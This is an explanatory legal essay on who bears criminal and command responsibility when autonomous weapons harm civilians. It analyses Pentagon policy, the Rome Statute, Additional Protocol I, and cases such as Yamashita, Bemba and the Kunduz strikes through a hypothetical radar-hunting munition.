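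Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the directive's drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could help by writing human judgment into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's phrase without defining it. The draft's reporting rules may do more for accountability, because they would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests.

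### What an outsider can learn

Suppose a journalist wants to know who approved the 0.9 threshold in an American munition. She can identify the offices whose approval the weapon needed from the directive, and public records will show who held those offices at the time. She probably cannot find out whether they approved this weapon, whether it was exempt or whether the deputy secretary waived the review. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Even if she obtained the approval document, it might cover the weapon as a whole without mentioning the threshold.

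A congressional committee or an inspector general would have a much better chance. The directive requires methods, data sources and design documentation to be transparent and auditable, but only to "relevant personnel" in the department. An investigator with access could ask for the test results, the legal review, the two approvals and any finding that the weapon was exempt. If the test report used a threshold of 0.9 and the approval relied on that report, the officials who approved the weapon would find it hard to argue that the setting was the engineer's choice alone.

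In the other four states, she could learn which body should have reviewed the weapon but usually not what it concluded. Sweden's procedure would give her the best starting point, because the ordinance assigns the review to a separate body whose task is public. A member of parliament could ask the minister whether the delegation had examined a particular weapon and whether the agency had followed its advice, but the minister might refuse, citing secrecy.

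The casualty ceiling is harder to trace in all five states. It normally appears in the orders for a particular operation, which governments keep secret while the fighting lasts and often long afterwards. The weapons review file may not contain it, so an investigator would have to obtain the headquarters' order and find out who signed it.

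## Criminal liability of those who launch the attack and those who write the software

Identifying who signed the order that set the casualty ceiling does not establish that the signer committed a crime. A person is guilty only if they had the required mental element and either carried out an unlawful attack or took part in it in a way that criminal law recognises. These conditions are harder to meet when several people each decided part of the attack in advance than when one officer orders the shelling of a particular town.

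### The elements of the crime

Two treaties define the war crime of disproportionate attack. Additional Protocol I includes it among the grave breaches that member states must prosecute. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has its own version. The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, but the ICC can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member state's territory.

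| | Protocol, Article 85(3)(b) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Launching an indiscriminate attack that affects civilians | Launching an attack |
| Expected harm | "Excessive" compared with the military advantage | "Clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage |
| Actual harm | Death or serious injury | None needed |
| Mental element | Wilful, and knowing that the attack will cause excessive harm | Intentional, and knowing that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm |

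A report by SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains why these differences matter for autonomous weapons. Under the Protocol, a prosecutor must prove that the attack caused the deaths or injuries, which may be difficult if nobody can explain how the software reached its decision. ICC prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone died, but they must show that the expected harm $H$ exceeded $kA$ by more than a small amount. A ceiling set slightly too high could therefore lead to hundreds of unlawful strikes, none of which the ICC could punish.

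The word "overall" also helps the defence. Under a footnote in the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which member states adopted to guide the judges, the advantage may be remote from the target in time or place. An officer on trial for the hypothetical radar strike could argue that destroying any radar, even one without a launcher, made the next week's air raids safer.

The ICC's version of this crime applies only to international armed conflicts. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that the statute's list of crimes for civil wars has no equivalent. The ICC could not have charged anyone with this crime if the radar had belonged to a rebel group, so what follows assumes that two states are at war.

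### Who launches the attack

A commander who fires a shell at a building has plainly launched an attack on it. But the radar munition selected its target after take-off, so a defence lawyer might argue that the commander only launched a search and the machine launched the attack.

Gaeta rejects this argument. A few scholars treat any physical performance as an act, whether or not anyone willed it, and on their theory a robot that moves its arm could satisfy the act requirement of a crime. The traditional theory requires a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that expresses a person's will. Gaeta concludes that the person who uses the weapon always performs the act, even if the software chooses the target and chooses wrongly. If a guided missile malfunctions and hits a school, its crew has still launched an attack, and their criminal liability depends on whether they had a guilty mind.

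She compares this with a 2019 crash in a suburb of Los Angeles, in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. The comparison is imperfect, because Tesla drivers are supposed to watch the road, while the munition needs no supervision. But her conclusion seems right, since otherwise a commander could avoid liability by choosing a more autonomous weapon.

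Her reading also limits who can be a direct perpetrator. "Directing" an attack, the Rome Statute's term for attacks on civilians, seems to cover every step of the decision, while "launching" seems to cover only the use of force. The headquarters officer, the reviewing official and the engineer did not launch anything, so a prosecutor would have to charge them with ordering the crime, assisting it or contributing in some other way.

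A commander may also fail to stop an attack. Suppose he learned while the munition was circling that the launcher was gone, and he could have recalled the munition but did not. He would have breached his duty to take precautions, which includes cancelling the attack, but that breach is not in itself a war crime. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, asks whether a prosecutor could treat the failure as equivalent to launching the attack. She notes that most national systems allow this when the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of the Protocol also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about whether the ICC can punish them without it. In any system,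 the commander must have been able to act, so he would not be liable if the enemy had jammed the link.

### The footnote on value judgments

ICC prosecutors usually do not have to prove that the accused agreed with the court's moral assessment. If a crime requires "severe" suffering, a jailer who knew what he was doing to a prisoner can be guilty even if he never considered the suffering severe.

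Disproportionate attack is an exception, because another footnote in the ICC's *Elements of Crimes* "requires that the perpetrator make the value judgement" that the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the advantage.

Read literally, the footnote protects an officer who never weighed the civilian harm against the military advantage. He could know that attacking a broken truck will kill forty people, never consider whether that is excessive, and so lack the knowledge the crime requires. The footnote's second sentence supports a more sensible reading, because it bases any evaluation of the judgment on the information available to the accused at the time. Judges could therefore infer from what the officer knew that he must have realised the harm was clearly excessive, and disbelieve him if he denied it.

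The ICTY's trial judges had set a lower requirement in the *Galić* case. For a disproportionate attack, they required proof that the accused acted wilfully and knew of circumstances that gave rise to an expectation of excessive civilian casualties. They did not require proof that he himself had concluded the casualties would be excessive.

Even that approach requires an accused who knew roughly how many civilians would die and what the target was worth. Software and preset limits can divide this knowledge between people. In the radar strike, the munition estimated the four deaths after launch but did not show the commander the estimate. The headquarters officer had decided that five deaths would be acceptable without having a particular target in mind, so neither of them weighed the four deaths against the value of the radar. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal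 responsibility for war crimes*, describes a similar problem when a person relies on an algorithm and no human has the state of mind required for the crime, even though a human carries out the act.

Decision-support software gives an officer a much weaker excuse. If the screen shows a forecast of eighteen deaths and he knows that the target is a junior fighter, he can weigh the expected deaths against the target's value, and approving the strike expresses his judgment. A ceiling of twenty deaths permits the strike but does not order it, so he cannot easily claim that he was obeying orders. Under the Rome Statute, that defence fails in any case if the order was manifestly unlawful.

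SIPRI describes two views of whose judgment the law requires. On one, a single person, such as the commander, must be responsible for the decision to use the weapon and for every value judgment that goes with it. On the other, people along the chain of command share the task of complying with the law. The second view better describes how armies work, but it creates a serious problem for criminal law, because each person can say that someone else completed the judgment. If the commander has to adopt the ceiling of five deaths as his own view, a court can at least ask him why he thought that number was acceptable.

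### Whether conscious risk-taking is enough

The proportionality crime concerns harm to bystanders around a real target, so if the munition mistakes a bus for a radar, the likely charge is attacking civilians. Neither treaty has a separate crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the ICTY and the ICC have dealt with such attacks under this charge, according to Bo. The commander's guilt depends on his state of mind and on which court hears the case.

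| What the commander thought about hitting a bus | Legal term | ICC | ICTY | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted to | Direct intent | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He was virtually certain it would happen | Indirect intent | Guilty | Guilty | Usually guilty |
| He saw that it might happen and went ahead | Recklessness, or *dolus eventualis* | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Varies |
| It never occurred to him, but should have | Negligence | Not guilty | Not guilty | Rarely a war crime |

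*Dolus eventualis* is a civil-law term for foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. Recklessness, the common-law term, means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Lawyers have long debated the difference, but both terms describe a person who knowingly risks other people's lives.

The ICC's stricter position comes from Article 30 of its statute, which requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. Massingham and McKenzie interpret this as requiring at least virtual certainty about the result. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed its narrow approach in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, when it declined to base liability on accepting a risk. Some scholars still argue that the word "intentionally" in the statute's list of war crimes has its own, wider meaning.

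The Protocol uses "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary and the ICTY interpret to include recklessness. SIPRI therefore suggests that a reckless user of an autonomous weapon might be guilty under the Protocol but not at the ICC. This suggestion is more persuasive for the bus than for the radar, because the Protocol adds the words "in the knowledge" for disproportionate attacks. A commander who only suspected that the harm would be excessive would therefore have a good defence under either treaty.

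In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that the crime of attacking civilians should include conscious risk-taking. Someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack behaves criminally, but escapes liability under a test of virtual certainty. For example, the officers who attacked people listed by Lavender arguably took this risk knowingly if they knew the program's error rate and still made only a cursory check of each listing. Lawyers have also debated recklessness in the case of the strike on a school in Minab during the war in Iran.

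However, Bo found that the lower standard would often not be enough. Recklessness requires a person to notice the risk, and working with software changes what people notice. An officer who sees a label shown with high confidence may never consider that it could be wrong.

Statistics create another difficulty. Suppose each strike has a 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong object, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 30 strikes is

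$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

If each strike has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the wrong object, the chance that at least one of 100 strikes will do so is over 99.99 percent. A headquarters can therefore be virtually certain that such errors will occur, although each commander takes only a one-in-ten risk. Criminal courts try particular attacks, so they may find that nobody had the necessary certainty about a strike that hit a bus. They would also be wary of treating statistical certainty as intent, since a government that builds a motorway can be just as sure that people will die on it.

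National courts apply the definition of the crime that their legislature chose. Under German law, launching a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker was certain that the excessive harm would occur. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz in Afghanistan, called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. An informant had told Klein's staff that only insurgents were there, and federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed this. An officer who relied on a software forecast of zero civilian deaths could offer the same defense.

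A rule that depends on knowledge also gives officers a reason to neglect their duty to monitor their weapons. *I Plead Ignorance* (Kwik, 2026) models how the mental state of a weapon's user changes after an incident with civilian casualties. If he investigates and discovers a flaw, he will know about the risk the next time he uses the weapon, but if he doesn't investigate, he may still be able to plead ignorance, because modern AI's behavior is hard to predict. An army that rarely counts the civilians it kills puts all its commanders in this position, whatever its reason for not counting.

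### The commander, the headquarters officer and the reviewer

The battalion commander performed the act by launching the munition. If he reasonably believed that the missile launcher still worked, he expected a real military advantage and did not commit the crime. If he had read a report that the launcher was gone, he knew that the radar was nearly worthless. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander was virtually certain civilians would die, which would be easier if he launched over a town than over open country. If the report was waiting unread in his inbox, he was careless, which is not enough to make him a war criminal.

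A commander may also rely on other people's work. SIPRI considers it unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and says that users may assume others developed and tested the weapon in good faith. But the weapons review can limit this excuse. Suppose the manual included the reviewer's warning that the munition ignores a target's value, and required commanders to confirm that value before launch. If a commander read the warning and launched without checking, the prosecutor would have evidence that he knew of this limitation.

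The headquarters officer who set the ceiling of five is harder to convict. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable if he orders, solicits or induces a crime that someone then commits or attempts. The ceiling limited attacks but did not order any. The case against him would be much stronger if he had told commanders to attack every radar, whatever its value, as long as the forecast stayed at five or below, because he would have deliberately excluded the comparison the law requires. The ICTY's standard would also help the prosecutor. Its appeal judges held that a person can be guilty of ordering a crime if he was aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit it in carrying out his order.

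Even so, if the commander had no guilty knowledge, he committed no war crime, so the headquarters officer did not order one. The Rome Statute partly solves this problem by covering a person who commits a crime "through another person", even an innocent one. But the officer would need guilty knowledge himself, and he did not know this radar existed when he set the ceiling. A separate doctrine covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

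The reported Israeli order of 7 October 2023 applied a ceiling of twenty civilian deaths even to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, so whoever issued it knew both the number of deaths allowed and the kind of target. A prosecutor could therefore cite this order, unlike the ceiling in the radar strike, as evidence that its author had made a value judgment in advance. The prosecutor would still have to link the order to a particular attack, prove that the harm was clearly excessive, and answer the Israeli military's claim that officers assessed each strike individually.

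The official who approved the munition probably committed no crime, even if he barely read the test results. Gaeta suggests this could change if courts read Article 36 as also imposing a duty on the individuals who develop or acquire a weapon. A serious failure to check the weapon's legality could then make them criminally responsible. She presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet properly explored. A basic objection is that no treaty makes failure to review a weapon a crime, and a court may not punish conduct that was not a crime at the time.

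### The engineer

Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack argued in a 2014 article on developers' liability for war crimes that as weapons become more autonomous, their operators lose control and software developers gain it. Winter (2021) takes up this argument in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*. Winter thinks criminal responsibility should follow control but finds that the ordinary forms of liability rarely apply to developers.

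An engineer who secretly programmed a weapon to attack civilians would be guilty, whether a court treated him as acting directly or through the soldiers who used it. The engineer in the radar strike did not do this, and Winter considers it unlikely that a developer would, since developers have little to gain and their colleagues would probably notice.

A more plausible charge is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. According to Winter, McFarland compares developers to the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas the Nazis used in their death camps. In 1946, a British military court tried three men from one supplier. It convicted the firm's owner and his deputy because it found they had known that the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted the third man, a technician. Most weapons engineers are much closer to the technician, because they expect their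 customers to attack military targets.

Winter rejects the comparison, arguing that the ICTY required an accomplice to direct his help specifically at a particular crime. A 1999 judgment used that wording, but the tribunal's appeal judges abandoned the requirement in 2014. Under their later approach, an accomplice can be liable if he knew his help would assist the crime and the help had a substantial effect. The Rome Statute is stricter, because the accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Winter's conclusion therefore holds for the ICC, where an engineer who wanted only to build a good radar-hunting weapon would not be liable as an accomplice.

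Elsewhere, the case would depend on what the engineer knew. He knows from the 0.9 threshold to expect some mistakes, but not when they will happen, whether anyone will be nearby, or whether the person who launches the weapon will be committing a crime. He can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime, so he is not one if the commander in the radar strike is innocent.

Timing is a further obstacle. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in view. She concludes that, in principle, they cannot be responsible for war crimes when the weapon fails. She reports that Bo disagrees. In Bo's view, programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with the law, and their control continues while others use it, so they could be responsible if they understood and foresaw the risk of a crime.

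Gaeta's objection is strongest if the prosecutor charges the engineer as a perpetrator. An accomplice can help before the crime, and the crime will have the necessary link to the war. If the engineer is charged as an accomplice, the early date of his work matters mainly as evidence that he did not know what the army would do with it. McFarland's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* uses the term "ex ante conduct" in discussing developers' liability.

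Software updates make the timing problem less important. Suppose the war has begun, and reports reach the manufacturer that the munition keeps killing civilians beside radars that no longer have launchers. The army asks for a new version that attacks more often, and the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.8 without fixing the fault. He is now working on a weapon in use in a particular war, and he knows it is killing civilians. A conviction would still be difficult, but he could no longer say that he had only an abstract product in mind.

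Winter's own solution is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the ICTY developed for people who pursue a common criminal purpose. Its extended form also covers crimes outside the agreed plan, if they were foreseeable and the accused knowingly took the risk. Winter would presume that programmers in the armed forces could foresee violations and that developers of general commercial software could not, and would make no presumption about defence contractors. Winter also expects awareness of the risk to depend on the programmer's task. Someone who wrote code to monitor fuel would rarely be aware of it, while someone who automated collateral damage estimates probably would be, because they would have dealt with the method's limitations themselves.

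Extended joint criminal enterprise would cover some developers, but it requires an initial criminal purpose. Winter's examples include a plan to occupy another country unlawfully. Destroying an enemy's air defences is a normal aim in war, and an engineer who shares it has not joined a criminal enterprise. The extended doctrine is also controversial. The UN-backed tribunal for the Khmer Rouge found in 2010 that it had not been customary law in the 1970s, and the Rome Statute does not include it.

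### Negligence and neglect of duty

Most of the failings in the radar strike were careless at worst. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, according to SIPRI. In others, prosecutors and commanders have to rely on military offences and discipline.

The most useful of these offences is dereliction of duty. Under American military law, a service member is guilty if he had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. British service law also makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the civilian harm was excessive or that the accused foresaw it, but she does have to identify the duty. If standing orders told the commander to confirm a radar's value within an hour of launch and he didn't, the case is fairly simple. If they gave him only a ceiling, he obeyed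 them, and the prosecutor would have to rely on a vaguer duty of care.

Negligent homicide is a charge for the deaths themselves. The American manual for courts-martial, which SIPRI quotes, defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. An officer who accepted a casualty estimate without noticing that it was seven hours old would fit this definition. However, combatants are legally privileged to take part in hostilities, so a killing in a lawful attack is not homicide. The prosecutor would probably have to show that the attack was unlawful, which would raise the same dispute about proportionality.

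In October 2015, six years after Klein's strike, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to strike a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. In Klein's case, the German military closed its disciplinary inquiry as well and later promoted him to general.

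Military discipline for dereliction of duty covers more people than war crimes law does, including an officer who failed to ask an obvious question. But the armed forces decide whether to discipline their own members, and the ICC cannot try anyone for dereliction of duty. A charge of neglecting a checklist also does not record that civilians died in an unlawful attack.

Military law doesn't apply to everyone involved in the radar strike. It covers the commander and the headquarters officer, and also the reviewing official if he is in uniform. A civilian in the same post would usually face only workplace discipline. An engineer at a private company is normally outside the military justice system, although the company may face a civil claim.

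An army could extend the reach of these offences by giving specific duties to named posts. It could order the headquarters officer to record his reasons for the ceiling, and the reviewer to test whether the weapon responds to a target's value. If either failed to do so, a prosecutor could bring a case without proving what that person knew about any particular strike. The army could write similar duties for the engineer into its contract with the manufacturer, but an engineer who neglected them would normally put the company in breach of contract rather than commit a crime.

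## Command responsibility

Armed forces often answer questions about targeting software by saying the commander is responsible. Soldiers usually mean this in a broad, professional sense. A navy can remove a captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep, without proving he did anything wrong, because he commanded it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that AI does not fundamentally alter the moral structure behind this idea. Artillery and bombers had already distanced the people who use force from those it harms.

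Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a criminal doctrine that makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that subordinates commit. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* distinguishes this from the liability of a commander who orders a crime, which is based on what he did rather than what he failed to do. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, a commander can also violate IHL through conduct that is not a war crime at the ICC. An official who calls the commander responsible for a strike may be using the word much more broadly than the criminal doctrine does, and may mean only that the commander could lose his post.

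### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine began with the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded the defence of the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops murdered and raped civilians on an enormous scale. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control them and sentenced him to death, although prosecutors had not shown that he ordered the crimes. His lawyers argued that the American offensive had cut him off from his units, so that he neither knew about the crimes nor could have stopped them. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court voted six to two not to overturn the conviction. Critics have argued ever since that the commission punished him for his rank.

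The United States was more lenient with its own officers. Ernest Medina commanded the company that carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. At his trial in 1971, an army judge told the jury that a commander could be convicted only if he had actual knowledge of the crimes. The jury acquitted Medina.

Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977, addresses superiors' responsibility for breaches by their subordinates. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it, if they knew or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or would happen. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches.

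In 1998, the ICTY issued the first major international judgment on command responsibility since the trials after the Second World War. The case concerned a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia, where guards had killed and tortured Serb detainees. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, because he had controlled the guards in practice, whether or not anyone had formally appointed him. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a coordinator of Bosnian forces in the area, because he had influence but no command over the camp. That year, states included a version of the doctrine in Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

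### The elements

| Element | ICTY | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | The accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime | The same |
| Crime | A subordinate committed a crime or was about to | The same |
| Knowledge | He knew or had reason to know | A military commander knew or should have known; a civilian superior knew, or consciously disregarded clear information |
| Failure | He did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it | He did not take such measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities |
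| Causal link | None needed | The crime resulted from his failure to exercise control properly |

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Judges look for evidence such as the power to give orders that people obey, to discipline them and to withdraw them from the field. Influence alone is not enough, so an engineer who advises a brigade on the settings of its targeting system is not its superior, even if his advice strongly affects its strikes.

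The knowledge tests differ on whether a commander must seek out information about his troops. The ICTY required that he have some information that put him on notice, though it could be quite general. Its appeal judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he "should have known" in the circumstances. The ICC's pre-trial judges in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, took this to mean that a commander must actively find out what his troops are doing and can be guilty if he negligently fails to.

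A commander whose army does not count the civilians it kills may be safer from liability under the ICTY's test, because no information about the deaths reached him. The ICC could ask why he never set up a count. Outside the ICC, the customary rule that binds the United States and Israel is closer to the ICTY's test.

Civilian superiors have more protection than military commanders. Article 28(b) makes ministers or company executives liable only if they knew of their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This test would apply to the manager of the engineer who set the 0.9 threshold, but only if the engineer had committed a crime.

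Lawyers also dispute whether a commander's failure must have contributed causally to the crime. As the Peace and Justice Initiative notes, the text of the ICC's statute requires a causal link, while the position elsewhere is less clear. The requirement makes little sense for a failure to punish, since the crime has already happened. Software might make the link easier to prove when a commander failed to prevent a crime. If a munition records its sensor data, investigators can replay a strike with the setting the commander should have ordered and see whether the munition would still have attacked.

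### Bemba and reasonable measures

Bemba sent troops into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to help its president fight a rebellion, and the troops murdered, raped and looted. The ICC's trial judges convicted him in 2016. They found that the steps he took, including letters to officials and an inquiry that did not pursue reports of rape, were grossly inadequate and mainly intended to protect his force's reputation.

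In June 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating in a foreign country, where his force partly depended on the local authorities. They also held that a wish to protect an army's reputation does not make a commander's measures less adequate. A commander may weigh the drawbacks of each measure and choose the least disruptive one that he can reasonably expect to work. Judges who convict a commander must identify what he should have done in practice, rather than list everything he might have done. In ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, one contributor objected that the ruling erodes the foundations of command responsibility.

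Under the Bemba ruling, a commander who learns that the radar munition ignores a target's value would not have to ground every munition. He could instead require a fresh report on the target before launch, if he reasonably expected that to solve the problem. But a prosecutor could meet the ruling's demand for specifics much more easily than in Bemba's case, because the available settings are on a list and a log would show whether the commander changed any of them. Distance is also less of an excuse, because a headquarters a thousand kilometres away can lower a casualty ceiling for all its units with one message, whereas Bemba had to investigate soldiers in another country.

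Another part of the ruling makes patterns of crimes harder to prosecute. The majority held that measures too weak to stop widespread crimes may still have been adequate for the few crimes in the conviction. If a headquarters made a modest correction after 300 questionable strikes and prosecutors could prove crimes in only three of them, they would have to show that the correction was inadequate for those three.

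### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Some scholars would apply the doctrine directly to the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon resembles his relationship with his soldiers, who also make their own decisions within limits he sets. He can give the weapon instructions, restrict where and for how long it operates, monitor it and withdraw it.

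They accept that this control has limits. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, worked inside a closed network where its operators could not communicate with it. A commander might not have effective control over such a weapon, or over a munition whose radio link the enemy has jammed. But they add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where he could neither control it nor reliably predict what it would do.

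Spadaro replies in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon. An officer can withdraw a howitzer or limit where it fires, but that does not make the howitzer a subordinate. Effective control is a relationship between people, who can understand orders and fear punishment. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but this shows only how people perceive such weapons.

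Spadaro also argues that a commander could never carry out the duty to punish, because he cannot discipline a machine or send it to a prosecutor. Buchan and Tsagourias offer a partial answer. The Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which the *Bemba* trial judges defined as putting down or restraining, and switching off a weapon restrains it. The inability to punish a machine is therefore not decisive, since a commander who can deactivate it can at least prevent further harm.

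The decisive problem is that the doctrine requires a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. The first is to say that a machine can have the knowledge a crime requires, because it senses its surroundings and its programmers have coded the consequences of its actions into it. The second, which they prefer, is to count the harmful act alone as the crime. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while too mentally ill to be guilty, whose commander can still be liable for failing to stop him. They also point out that a commander can be liable even if nobody has identified which of his soldiers did the killing, and so no court can have examined the killer's state of mind.

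Neither comparison works well for unlawful attacks. As Spadaro says, mental illness is an exceptional excuse for someone who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine never could be. Judges who cannot name the soldiers who shot a row of prisoners can still infer that the killers meant to do it, but they cannot infer the same about a bomb that hits a passing train. Attackers sometimes kill civilians lawfully or by accident, and the mental element often separates these deaths from war crimes. If the law did not require it, a commander could face prosecution over any mistaken strike that he failed to prevent, including one by a human pilot who reasonably believed he was bombing an empty bridge.

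The two sides also disagree about what a superior is guilty of. ICTY judges held in 2005 that he is responsible for neglecting his own duty, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, and not as if he had committed them himself. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on this reading. If the offence is neglect, it matters less whether the system he failed to control had a guilty mind. But Article 28 makes the superior responsible "for crimes", and Spadaro cites a commentary finding that most scholars and judges take those words literally. Even on the ICTY's reading, a subordinate must have committed a crime or been about to commit one.

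### Proposals to change the law

Other scholars accept that the present doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons and would change it. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, would require commanders to keep assessing and adjusting these weapons, and hold them responsible if they failed to. James Kraska, who teaches at the US Naval War College, writes of "command accountability", which includes administrative measures as well as criminal liability. Justice in Conflict argues that the existing forms of liability, including command responsibility, must evolve to deal with autonomous warfare. States could make such changes by amending the Rome Statute, adopting a new treaty, or changing their military manuals and penal codes, in which case customary law might follow.

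The main objection is fairness. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, considers it unjust to convict a commander for the actions of a weapon he could neither predict nor punish. Spadaro adds that critics already fault the doctrine for convicting superiors of crimes much graver than their own neglect, and that dropping the need for a guilty subordinate would make that mismatch worse. Spadaro would instead ensure that someone has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible, so that the ordinary doctrine could then apply to that person's superiors.

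Her objection is persuasive against stretching Article 28, but less so against creating a separate offence with a lower sentence. A commander who ignores ten reports that a weapon is killing bystanders has done something seriously wrong, even if every operator is innocent. A court could convict him of negligently supervising a weapon without calling him a war criminal. Several armies could already charge him with neglecting his duty, so the new offence would be useful mainly where military law does not cover him or his own service does not want to prosecute.

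### Where the doctrine still applies

A commander can be liable for war crimes that subordinates commit using software. An operator who attacks a village by entering false information, so that an autonomous munition treats houses as radars, commits a war crime just as he could with a rifle. If his commander knew about the plan and could have stopped it, the commander is liable too. The same rules apply to a military programmer who deliberately removes hospitals from a no-strike list, as long as he belongs to the chain of command and prosecutors can link his act to the later attack.

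A programmer may occasionally be a superior. Buchan and Tsagourias imagine a case in which a programmer controls how weapons operate and a commander decides when to use them, so that both share control. They think this would be very rare, and they do not count manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise a weapon for military use as superiors. The reviewer who approved the radar munition would therefore not be a superior even on their broad view.

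Known patterns of harm are a more common problem. Spadaro argues that the first malfunction may not be a crime, because nobody expected it, but that it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If they keep using the weapon, later violations may be crimes, and the superior may have to take it out of service until engineers fix it. This describes the superior's duty correctly but overstates how easily a prosecutor could win at the ICC. An operator who knows that a weapon has failed once knows that another failure is more likely, but not that it is virtually certain. If he launches it again, he may be reckless without committing a crime the ICC would punish, and then his superior is not liable under Article 28 either.

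The need for a guilty subordinate can also make a commander harder to convict if he withholds information. Suppose a general receives reports that the munition keeps killing civilians for almost no military gain. If he passes them to his battalion commanders and lets them keep using it, they may acquire the guilty knowledge that makes both them and him liable. If he withholds the reports, his subordinates remain innocent and he is not liable under command responsibility. Prosecutors would then have to argue that he committed the crime himself by using innocent officers, and prove his own intent and knowledge. Under the "should have known" test, a commander can be liable for staying ignorant, but not if his subordinates are ignorant too.

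The duty to investigate applies after an attack. A commander who learns that an operator deliberately falsified a target's data can be liable for closing the case, even if he could not have prevented the strike. Often he will not know at first whether a strike was a crime or a software error. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the duty to act begins before anyone has established guilt, since a commander finds out by investigating. He can be convicted of failing to investigate only if there was a crime, but he takes a large risk by assuming there wasn't one.

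A further difficulty is that a weapon's settings can outlast the posting of the commander who chose them. An officer may set a threshold in January that operators abuse in February, then leave in March before his successor discovers the abuse in May. International courts have refused to convict a new commander for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias think this is a mistake, since the new commander is the one who can reprogram the weapon or withdraw it. Changing this rule would matter more for software than for soldiers, because a bad setting remains in use until somebody changes it. Under the present law, the successor becomes liable only if his own subordinates go on to commit crimes using that setting.

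### What gives a commander notice

The *Čelebići* judges listed evidence from which a court can infer a commander's knowledge, including the number and type of crimes, their duration, how widespread they were, and where the commander was at the time. Targeting software could add a record of every strike to this evidence. Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish between a weapon that reports its target before attacking and one that reports afterwards. A commander who reads that a weapon has selected a civilian target, and has time to stop it, knows what is about to happen. He lacks that knowledge if the report arrives a fraction of a second before the attack, or if it is buried in more data than his staff can read.

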